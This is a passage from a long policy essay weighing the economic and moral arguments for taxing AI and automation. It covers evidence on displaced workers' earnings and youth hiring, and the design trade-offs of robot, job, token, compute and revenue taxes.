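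Virginia's counties tax property by value, including machines, rather than charging firms for what they use. Taxes on data centres' computer equipment alone brought Prince William County $34 million in 2022. In neighbouring Loudoun County, data centres supply 38% of general fund revenue on less than 3% of the land, according to slides by the county's economic development chief, Rizer (2025). *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, a post on the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion, quotes the county as saying that it receives $26 in tax for every $1 of services it provides to data centres, and that the growth in this revenue has helped it meet its schools' needs.

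A tax on machines can fund schools even though machines don't use them, but the revenue goes to the county where the machines are. If a bookkeeper lives in Ohio and the AI service that replaced her runs in Loudoun County, Virginia, her children's school gets nothing from Loudoun's tax.

Prince William County also shows how much a tax on machines can change. It used to tax data centres' computers at $1.25 per $100 of value, while most other business equipment and vehicles were taxed at $3.70. In 2019, PFM advised that a jump to $3.70 would probably hurt the industry. The county raised the rate in steps, reaching $3.70 in 2024 (Prince William County, 2025). The same report records 240 megawatts of new capacity at one type of data centre, though developers had probably committed to much of that before the last increase.

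PFM measured what the county spends because of data centres, while the benefit principle concerns what their owners gain, so an owner cannot cite PFM's ratio as proof of overpaying thirteen times over. A court that settles a dispute over a billion-dollar contract, for example, costs the public little and may be worth a great deal to both companies. Supporters of a tax can also argue that owners have gained from schools, through the engineers who designed the system and the writers whose text trained it. They can add that owners gain from their customers' health care, since people who are ill and out of work buy less, but this is true of every business with customers and does not explain why an automated one should pay more.

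### Whether past spending creates a debt

A gift does not normally create a debt. When a new shopping mall brings customers to nearby shops, its owners cannot bill those shops. Voyiakis, who uses this example, draws on Adam Smith's discussion of bridge tolls to explain when a benefit does justify a charge. The toll is fair because users gain from the bridge, the money maintains it, and they can avoid paying by not crossing. In general, Voyiakis argues, people who gain from an institution cannot object to paying when it needs the money to keep going, it has not infringed an important liberty of theirs, and the charge is not too heavy for someone in their position. The charge should also allow for the good reasons some people may have to value the service differently from others.

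Schools and public research meet these conditions fairly well. The early internet has already been paid for, but schools and universities still need money, and the next generation of companies will depend on them. Warren's speech asked factory owners to "pay forward for the next kid who comes along". On this reading, the charge would depend on what schools need now, not on what the founders' own education cost.

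The benefit argument is harder to apply to the public's writing. Voyiakis concludes that a tax on those who enjoy the norms of trust, restaurants and cultural life that make people want to live in a city is not a payment for benefit, because people create these things mainly for their own sake and the tax does not sustain them. Someone who answered programming questions on a forum for fun seems to be in much the same position.

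Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that the companies took the material without permission, which is an argument for compensation. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for copying about half a million pirated books. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that similar claims by website owners could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The comparison is weak, because the settlement was for pirated copies and most websites are open for anyone to read. A national fund would also pay residents who wrote nothing and leave out foreigners whose writing trained the same models.

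Even if public schools and research create a debt, AI companies share it with other firms. Banks, drug companies and bakeries that take orders online all use the internet and educated staff. A firm that keeps its bookkeeper uses the same courts and roads as a rival that replaces its own with AI, and it still employs someone educated at public expense, so under the benefit principle it may owe more than the rival.

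Supporters could reply that AI companies depend on the public far more than a bakery does, because, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, their models would be worthless without the public's data. But a supermarket would be worthless without roads, and few people conclude that the public should own part of it. The companies differ in how much they gain, and a tax on profits already accounts for that.

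The case for an extra charge is stronger where the profit tax fails. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a report that Tesla paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years, and they point out that young technology companies often become very large before they report a profit. These are good reasons to repair the profit tax or to tax the same gains another way, but they apply whether or not a company's product replaces workers.

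It also matters who ends up with the gain. If AI companies compete hard, the price of the bookkeeping service falls towards its cost, and the value of the public's research and writing passes to the firms that buy the service and then to their customers. The public would already receive much of its return as lower prices. If one company dominates and keeps its prices high, the return stays with its shareholders, and a tax on monopoly profits would collect it.

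### Measuring benefits, and helping people who cannot pay

Critics of the benefit principle first object that benefits are hard to measure. A new highway helps the haulier who drives on it, but it also helps a family on the old country road, which is now quiet. Voyiakis accepts that such indirect benefits can be larger than the direct ones. A full accounting would also require knowing what a company would earn with no courts or schools, which nobody can observe.

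Users also have a reason to understate what a service is worth to them, as Cara did in the streetlight example. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that people vote on each service together with the taxes to pay for it, and that everyone must agree, so that people who understated their interest would risk losing the service. Later writers found unanimity too demanding.

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel make the most damaging criticism, which is that requiring everyone to pay for what they receive is incompatible with supporting the destitute, who receive the most and are least able to pay for it. Applied strictly, the rule would make the dismissed bookkeeper pay for her own unemployment benefit and retraining. Lindahl himself assumed that property was already justly distributed before anyone worked out a fair share of the cost.

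Voyiakis agrees that the principle fails as a rule for all taxes but defends it as one reason among several. An entrepreneur whose lorries depend on a bridge and a disabled person who has no other way across may both value the bridge highly. It is fair to ask the entrepreneur to pay more for it, but often unfair to ask the same of the disabled person. The state can therefore charge a company for what it gains from public services and still help people who have contributed nothing. This answers Murphy and Nagel's objection, but redistribution, which is most of what supporters want to do for displaced workers, still has to be justified in some other way.

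### Weinzierl: taxes that make the system acceptable

The economist Matthew Weinzierl has worked to bring the benefit principle back into tax theory. He starts from the premise that people's ability to earn depends partly on public services, so treating it as a gift of nature is a mistake. He showed that a tax system built on this idea comes reasonably close to the progressive taxes that governments charge, though he did not claim that the idea is morally correct.

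In the more recent *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) says that a deeper purpose of taxation is "to legitimate the political-economic system", an argument that does not depend on measuring benefits. Most countries tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, although much of modern tax theory advises against taxing capital income. Weinzierl suggests that these countries may have judged public acceptance of the system to be worth more than the investment these taxes discourage. He expects them to find this reasoning more persuasive once the owners of advanced AI have made such large gains. He also says that some lost investment would be a minor concern in a very rich economy.

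Some evidence suggests the politics works as he describes. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, opposed a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives. Sacks blamed AI executives for advertising the technology's risks without explaining its benefits.

Weinzierl doesn't estimate how much a tax would increase acceptance, so the argument could be used to defend any popular tax, including a wasteful one. People also do not always like the taxes that match benefits most closely. Voyiakis cites research that found less support for charging drivers by the mile than for taxing their fuel. Weinzierl's reasoning also concerns people who have become very rich from AI, and a charge on a small firm's bookkeeping software would do little to reassure anyone about them.

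### Taking the return in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that the public collect its return as an owner. Each AI company would make a single tax payment in newly issued shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $1,000 each, and the rate is 5%. It issues about 5.3 million new shares to a public fund, which then owns 5% of the company. The company is still worth $100 billion, so the value of each share falls to $950. The existing shareholders lose $5 billion, and the company pays no cash.

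A company that has never made a profit can still pay in shares, which avoids the problem with profit taxes. Payment in shares also removes the need to estimate the company's future income, since the fund gains if AI succeeds and loses if it fails. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that public shareholders could press companies on matters such as discrimination by algorithms. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, quotes their argument that the plan would give the Treasury the same interest as investors, so a company could no longer report large earnings to shareholders and small ones to the tax authority.

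Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite precedents such as public pension funds in California and the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, but acknowledge that those funds bought their shares. A closer case is a legal settlement in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI gave the people it had harmed a 23% stake.

The proposal would also tax companies that start building AI later, so their investors would put up all the money but receive 95% of the proceeds. A project that costs $100 would have to return the equivalent of $105.26 to break even. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this to reduce investment, and they also expect lawsuits claiming that the state has taken property without paying for it. A government could avoid both problems for future research by asking for shares when it awards a grant, since the company could then refuse the money.

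The benefit principle does not determine the rate, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz call largely a political question. In *Sharing the Algorithm* they did not contemplate a controlling stake, but in a later essay they support Senator Sanders's bill, which would take 50%. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* mentions a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed giving the government 5%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose a voluntary deal of that kind because the shares might carry no votes, a later administration could give them up, and the public might never learn what the company received in exchange.

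Public ownership would give the state a financial interest in the industry it regulates. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect public shareholders to demand more scrutiny of AI companies. But the fund would earn more each time a firm replaced a bookkeeper with AI, and a government that relied on its dividends would have a reason not to slow automation. The bookkeeper's old employer would pay nothing, because the tax falls on companies that own AI systems and on their major suppliers.

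## Where the views part: what happens to displaced workers

The arguments about lost customers, wasted resources and lost revenue each hold only if a displaced worker recovers less than some share of her old pay, and that share varies widely from one argument to the next. The argument that AI companies owe the public for schools and research does not depend on what happens to her.

### How much pay she would have to recover

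The table shows the income replacement rate at which each argument fails for the $50,000 bookkeeper. It leaves out integration costs and her unemployment benefit.

| Argument for the tax | Holds if she recovers less than | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms lose her as a customer | 100% | Pay and benefits |
| Replacing her wastes resources, AI costs $15,000 | 30% | Value of her new work |
| Replacing her wastes resources, AI costs $40,000 | 80% | Value of her new work |
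| The budget loses, firm pays tax on its extra profit | 34% | Taxed pay |
| The budget loses, firm pays no tax on its extra profit | 95% | Taxed pay |

The argument about customers has the easiest threshold to meet, because any loss of income cuts a displaced worker's spending. But the tax it supports shrinks with her loss. With seven firms, it falls from $15,000 a job if she recovers 30% of her pay to about $5,400 if she recovers 75%. Public payments also affect the arguments differently. A dollar of unemployment benefit lets her spend as much as a dollar of pay, so it weakens the argument about customers, but it costs the treasury money and produces nothing.

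The arguments about borrowing limits and job premiums depend more on how displaced workers' pay changes over time than on their average loss. A worker whose pay drops and then recovers may only need a loan, while a permanent drop is what we would expect if the worker had lost a job premium.

The 30% rate in the layoff trap is an illustration, not an estimate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the true rate could exceed 100% if building data centres and power plants created better-paid jobs fast enough. They expect it to stay below 100% because workers in past mass layoffs lost a lot of income for a long time.

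### What earlier layoffs did to earnings

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) linked the quarterly earnings of Pennsylvania workers to information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left distressed firms had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year, and their earnings had started to fall before they left. The size of the loss depended more on the local job market and the worker's old industry than on age or sex, which made little difference.

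A 25% loss means people recovered about 75% of their earnings. At that rate, the seven firms would automate 68 jobs in 100 when 57 or 58 would be best for them jointly, a much narrower gap than the one between 65 and 35. The treasury would gain about $5,400 a year from the bookkeeper's replacement if her firm paid tax on its extra profit, and lose about $2,800 if it paid none. Replacing her would add to output if the service cost $15,000 but waste resources if it cost $40,000. So the study that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite supports a tax little more than a third as large as the one in their example.

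Long-serving workers have the most to lose, so 25% probably overstates the loss for the average dismissed worker. But the pattern extends beyond Pennsylvania in the 1980s. Five years after losing their jobs in the Great Recession, workers in Washington State earned 16% less than people in stable jobs.

Recent figures suggest that displaced workers now find it harder to regain their old wage. Every two years the US government surveys people who lost a job involuntarily in the previous three years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that 7.4 million people lost jobs this way from 2023 to 2025. Of those who had held a full-time job for at least three years and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. Most of these people did not lose their jobs to AI.

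Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used the same survey to study workers displaced since 2025 from jobs that AI could do. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger workers took about three weeks longer.

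Mei compares displaced workers with other displaced workers, so these delays come on top of the usual losses from displacement. But workers whose jobs AI could do may have lost them for other reasons. The second estimate is also less reliable than the first, because the survey dates from January 2026, when few people dismissed in 2025 had been out of work for a full year.

### Young people whom firms did not hire

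The most discussed evidence on AI concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. It compares employment in occupations that AI is more and less able to do, adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. In the occupations AI is most able to do, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

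In their August 2026 revision, which uses data up to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the gap at 19%. They find no sign of economy-wide job losses. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. It appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work.

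A relative gap in employment is easy to misread as a count of lost jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment in exposed occupations is then 18% lower than in the others (90 against 110), although everybody is still working. The same gap could also arise if all the workers missing from exposed occupations were jobless.

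Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points to another possible cause, the rise in interest rates, which made hiring more expensive in some of the same industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains after they allow for interest rates and remote work, and after they leave out technology firms. But they acknowledge that the gap narrows when they control for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

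*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to look for harm from AI. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase on these comparisons.

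Both results can be right. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from the exposed occupation but does not count as unemployed. The arguments for a tax then depend on how much less she earns in the café, which neither result measures.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations across the whole workforce has changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 (*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, Brookings' website). If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the occupations most at risk would shrink as a share of all jobs. After 33 months, the Lab found that the mix was broadly stable. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

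The Yale test would miss a loss confined to one small group. If 3% of workers were aged 22 to 25 and in exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall among them would change the occupations of only about 0.6% of all workers. The Yale finding is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but only weak evidence against the Stanford finding.

### Longer searches rather than more dismissals

Researchers at the regional Federal Reserve Banks have found the same pattern among the unemployed. Kaymak (2026) shows in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations are not losing jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

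Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, grouped people by how steadily they had worked. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the chance that an unemployed person would find a job fell by 13 percentage points for those with the steadiest records and by 2 points for a group with more spells out of work. In the Great Recession the falls were 19 and 10 points, so the gap between the groups was wider in the recent period. The chance fell most for workers in occupations exposed to AI. It fell only modestly for new entrants, which fits poorly with the idea that AI mainly hurts beginners.

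A companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), calculates how much of the overall decline since mid-2023 each group explains. Steady workers in exposed occupations account for at most about a third, because few of the unemployed belong to this group. Workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half. So something other than AI is also making it harder to find work, and a tax on automation would not address that part of the decline.

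California publishes a monthly count of unemployment insurance claims by exposure to AI. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts miss graduates who have not been hired, because claiming requires recent earnings.

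Severance pay and wage insurance can help workers who are dismissed, but not people who are never hired because a firm automates a vacant post. When the bookkeeper retires and the firm gives her work to the AI service, it saves the same $35,000 a year without dismissing anyone. Nobody can say who would have replaced her, but that person misses out on the job premium and on what they would have learned. Other firms lose the replacement's spending, just as they would lose a dismissed worker's. A charge on each job given to a machine could still apply, provided the tax authority counted unfilled posts.

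*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall.

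Irwin and Brown also quote Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, who wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Such jobs would raise the replacement rate for people whom firms dismissed or never hired.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

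Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find work, records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, and that hiring plans were up 36%.

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. In November alone they blamed it for 20,992, more than sixteen times October's number. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firm's Andy Challenger says that insurers and makers of consumer products now give this reason, as well as technology companies.

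About 2.5 million Americans a year lost jobs involuntarily between 2023 and 2025, so the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 equal about 6% of a normal year's displacement. That share could be too high, because employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary, which sounds better to investors. Announced cuts can also take years, as with Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The share could also be too low, because announcements don't cover the jobs that firms leave unfilled.

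### The economy in the third quarter of 2026

National figures for the third quarter look as if machines are doing more of the work. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, then raised the figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These businesses' output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, while hours worked did not change.

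Workers are getting a smaller share of US income. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and firms earn from production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7%, the lowest since that series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year after inflation.

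Automation could have caused the fall in the labour share, but the share also falls when firms raise prices faster than wages, or when an investment boom sends a growing part of national income to chip makers. The jump in productivity is also recent. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, hardly faster than the average of 2.2% since 1947. In manufacturing, where robots are most common, output per hour was slightly lower than a year before.

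A falling labour share also does not shrink the tax base when income grows this fast. With growth of 4.3%, a drop in the share from 50.6% to 49.6% would still leave total pay about 2% higher. Actual receipts are mixed. The 6% rise in withheld income tax in the 2026 fiscal year comfortably exceeded inflation, which reached 3.8% in October, but the 3% rise in payroll tax probably did not. Payroll tax may have grown more slowly because most of it applies only to pay below a ceiling, so it rises little when the best-paid get the largest rises.

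The wage tax base could weaken without any layoffs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using records of what people use AI for. In occupations with high AI use, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead find fewer jobs for young workers and little change in base pay.

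Edlich and Slok find the largest falls, 24.3%, among service workers. Their pay rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so it may have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year. If employers gained what workers lost, and everyone paid tax at the same rates as the bookkeeper and her firm, the treasury would lose about $1.3 billion, a tiny share of federal revenue.

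### Observations that would favour each side

Several findings would move a fair-minded person from one view towards another, although each has an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Finding | What it would support | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Profits fall across many industries while they lay off staff | A tax for lost customers | A price war, or weak sales that caused the layoffs |
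| People displaced by AI still earn much less after five years | A tax or wage subsidy to protect job premiums | A recession |
| Their pay drops, then recovers, and they cannot borrow meanwhile | Loans, or a temporary tax to slow automation | Retraining by choice |
| Total wages shrink while national income grows | Moving taxes from pay to profits or spending | Early retirement, an ageing population |
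| They find work within months at similar pay | No automation tax | A building boom that has yet to end |

The profit test could mislead. In the model, workers spend half their income on the product of the industry that employs them, but no real industry depends so much on its own staff. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record, but insurance clerks are a small part of any insurer's customers. If the trap exists, the lost sales will show up at supermarkets, landlords and carmakers. A better test would be whether local shops lose more sales than shops elsewhere when many employers in an area cut staff at once.

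The earnings test is slow because people who lost jobs to AI in 2025 will not have a five-year record until 2030. In the models of Rebelo and colleagues, a robot tax produces most of its benefit in its first decade, so a government that waited for the evidence would miss much of that benefit. But if it acted at once, it might be taxing automation to solve a problem that turned out not to exist.

Shorter records would still help. States already hold quarterly earnings records for unemployment insurance, the kind of data that Jacobson and colleagues used. If states also knew which firms had adopted AI and when, researchers could compare people who left those firms with people who left similar firms without AI, and see within a year or two whether the first group recovered closer to 30% or 95% of their pay. The same records would show whether the AI-adopting firms stopped hiring 22-year-olds,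 and what those who applied elsewhere ended up earning.

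## What the tax would be charged on, and which reason each version serves

A government could use earnings records to measure how badly automation hurts workers, but if it decided to act, it would still have to choose what to tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the economists Gordon and Patel complain that the debate has jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers have decided what a tax should achieve. Patel and Aparna Mathur have since written about the proposals in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence: What's on the table, and what's at stake* (2026).

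*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, has the longest list of proposals. Ten of its 34 taxes fall on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, and only four on employers that replace people with machines. The seven tax bases below cover most of what supporters have proposed.

| What the state taxes | Who sends in the payment | Who probably bears the cost | Easiest way to avoid it | Argument it fits best |
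|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Firms that buy them | Customers, and workers whom robots help | Build the robot into another machine | Narrowing wage gaps |
| Jobs given to machines | Employers | Employers at first, then customers | Buy from a firm that never had staff | Lost customers, lost job premiums |
| Tokens | AI companies | Firms that use AI, and their customers | Run a free model in-house | Offsetting the tax on wages |
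| Computing hardware and power | Data centre owners | Everyone who uses online services | Build abroad | Strain on grids and water |
| AI companies' revenue | AI companies | Their customers | Sell AI as part of something else | Raising money |
| Excess profits | AI companies | Their shareholders | Book the profit elsewhere | Giving the public a share of the gains |
| Final sales | Sellers | Households | Buy through a company account | Raising money |

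### Robots: a tax credit in South Korea and a vote in Europe

An expert in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" A welding arm in a car factory surely counts, but it is less clear whether a self-checkout machine does, and an AI service that replaces a bookkeeper has no physical form.

South Korea avoided the question of what to tax by changing an existing tax break. Companies could subtract between 3% and 7% of their spending on automation equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size. In 2017 the government decided to cut the credit by up to two percentage points. A company that lost the full two points owed $2,000 more in tax after buying a $100,000 machine. Commentators called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller.

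Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. That is encouraging, but a two-point change can only affect purchases that were barely worth making. The evaluation also provides little evidence about office software, and a government cannot take this approach any further once it has removed the credit completely.

The European Parliament considered a more direct version in February 2017. A draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had raised the idea of taxing robot owners to support or retrain the workers their robots displaced. Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask for European rules on robots, but it rejected the tax. Approving the idea would not have created a tax, because Parliament cannot levy one and European tax laws generally need the agreement of every member state.

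### Jobs given to machines

A charge on each job a firm automates most closely targets the harm in the layoff trap, where the corrective rate was $15,000 a job. It is also popular with working-class voters. In a June 2026 poll that Ramzanali cites, 69% of them supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to help workers.

A tax on layoffs caused by AI would be the hardest of these taxes to collect, because the tax authority has to know why a job disappeared. Employers blamed AI for roughly 142,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. If each had been taxed at $15,000, employers would have owed about $2.1 billion, and many would have given another reason for the cuts. A bill from Representative Sara Jacobs would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to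 fund jobs*). Such reports would be useful for research, but employers would report less honestly once a tax depended on them.

A charge for replacing workers also gives an advantage to new firms that never employed them. Suppose an accounting firm replaces its bookkeeper with the $15,000 AI service and pays a $15,000 charge every year, so the work costs it $30,000. A start-up that never employed a bookkeeper pays no charge and does the same work for $15,000. It can undercut the older firm, whose remaining staff may then lose their jobs too. The state could instead tax any firm whose payroll is small relative to its sales, but this would also tax oil traders and landlords.

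### The case for taxing tokens

A government can charge a token tax without determining why a job disappeared. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to create one, and Gates endorsed the idea the same month. In an op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar points out that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. A tax authority could use the same records.

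OnLabor, a blog about labour law, describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor". On this view, a token tax is equivalent to a payroll tax on machines, and it would remove the tax advantage firms get from replacing people. Gates and some executives at the investment firm Bridgewater make the same argument.

Casar gives another reason for taxing tokens in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. He argues that if companies replace more people with AI, they will buy more tokens, so the money for new jobs will grow with the need for them. He thinks profits are a worse base because they may have nothing to do with AI. That is a fair point, but token use also grows when AI helps people do their jobs better. Employment has been flat or rising in the occupations where people mostly use AI that way, so a state could collect a lot of token tax even if AI had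 put nobody out of work.

The expert who asked about robots similarly objects that nobody can say what one token is. In English a token is often a short word or part of a longer one, but every company divides text in its own way. If a company's next model treated whole phrases as single tokens, the same document would contain far fewer of them, and the company would owe less under a per-token tax for the same work. Casar wants to prevent this by taxing either the value of the tokens or the company's AI revenue, whichever gives the larger tax.

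### How a fixed charge drifts

Another weakness of a charge per token is that AI gets cheaper so quickly. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every year. Suppose the state sets a charge of $2 per million tokens when the price is $10, and the service that replaced the bookkeeper processes a billion tokens a year.

| Year | Price per million tokens | Firm's token bill | Fixed charge of $2 per million | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Tax of 20% instead |
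|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 20% | $2,000 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 200% | $200 |
| 3 | $0.10 | $100 | $2,000 | 2,000% | $20 |

As token prices fell, a per-token tax that began at a modest 20% would reach 2,000% by the third year unless lawmakers kept cutting the rate. A firm might want to use a billion tokens to sort old receipts, which would be worth $500 to it. In the third year the tokens would cost only $100, but the $2,000 tax would make the firm drop the idea. Yet the same tax would be far too small to save a $50,000 job.

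A percentage tax shrinks as tokens get cheaper, so by the third year it collects $20 from a firm whose bookkeeper is still gone. If the purpose is to correct a harm, the fixed charge suits that purpose better, because the harm from a lost job does not shrink with the price of tokens. But it would work only if each job always took the same number of tokens. If the next version of the service read the accounts three times to check its work, the charge would rise to $6,000 for the same lost job.

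The table assumes that the firm's use stays the same, but OpenAI also says that lower prices lead to much more use. If the firm processed ten times as many tokens each time the price fell by 90%, its token bill would stay at $10,000. The 20% tax would keep raising $2,000, but the fixed charge would reach $200,000 in the third year. Prices also fall more slowly for a firm that always buys the newest model, since OpenAI's figure is for a given level of ability. Lawmakers cannot know years ahead which pattern will hold, which is a good reason to prefer a percentage tax.

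### Free models and foreign sellers

Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on bought AI services would encourage companies to develop AI in-house, though they think few ordinary companies would do so if the tax were low. But companies could more easily download an open-weight model, which anybody can run on their own computers, instead of buying tokens.

Casar's bill covers this case by taxing a company directly if it uses an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). But the tax authority would then have to find out whether the company had used the model to replace people or to help them, a question that a token tax was supposed to avoid.

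Governments can tax foreign AI companies. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services and make the seller collect the tax at checkout. It is harder to stop a multinational from avoiding the tax by having its office abroad buy the AI service, do the accounts and send the finished books home.

The cost of a token tax would mostly reach businesses that use AI and then their customers, unless the AI company had no close rivals and could absorb some of it.

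### Computing hardware and power

Taxes on computing are easier to enforce, because utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use. These taxes also cover the computing that companies use to train new models, which a tax on sold tokens misses. But data centres also do many things besides AI, and Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind an ordinary web search should count as AI use, given that search results can become training data.

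A tax on power is a sensible way to make data centres pay for the strain they put on the grid, but it would hardly affect whether a business uses a person or a machine. Suppose the bookkeeping service uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year at ten cents each. A tax that doubled the price of power would add $100 to a $15,000 service. That amount would shrink as chips do more work with the same electricity.

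Several senators nevertheless want to use such taxes to help workers. Osmonbekov reports that Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and less favourable tax treatment for AI data centres, with some of the money going to people displaced by AI. Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly according to the energy their data centres use. Both plans could raise money for workers, but the amount would depend on electricity use rather than on how many people had lost their jobs.

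Under a sales tax on rented computing, the largest companies would pay nothing on their own use because they own their data centres, while smaller rivals that rent from them would pay the full tax. Faivre and Cen suggest charging for all use, including a company's own. The charge would have to be a fixed amount per unit, because internal use has no price, and it would drift in the same way as a fixed charge on tokens. If only one state adopted it, companies could also train their models in another.

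### Revenue and excess profits

A profits tax is the usual way to tax a rich company, but it currently collects little from AI. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites estimates that Amazon paid an effective rate of 1.4% and Microsoft 2.4%, compared with the standard 21%. The companies have only postponed some of this tax.

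A tax on revenue would reach companies that report no profit, but it would take a larger share of profit from companies with low margins. On $100 of sales, a 3% tax takes 6% of the profit of a company that made $50 and 60% of the profit of one that made $5. The tax can also build up when one company sells to another. Suppose a company buys $80 worth of access to an AI model and sells it on for $100 as a bookkeeping service. If both sales are taxed at 3%, the state collects $2.40 on the first and $3 on the second, a total of 5.4% of the final price.

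Companies could also hide AI revenue inside other revenue. If a software company charges $200 a month for an accounting package that includes an AI assistant, it can argue that $190 of that is for ordinary software. Faivre and Cen suggest treating a product as AI if the company advertises it as AI, which would also give companies a reason to stop exaggerating their products' use of AI.

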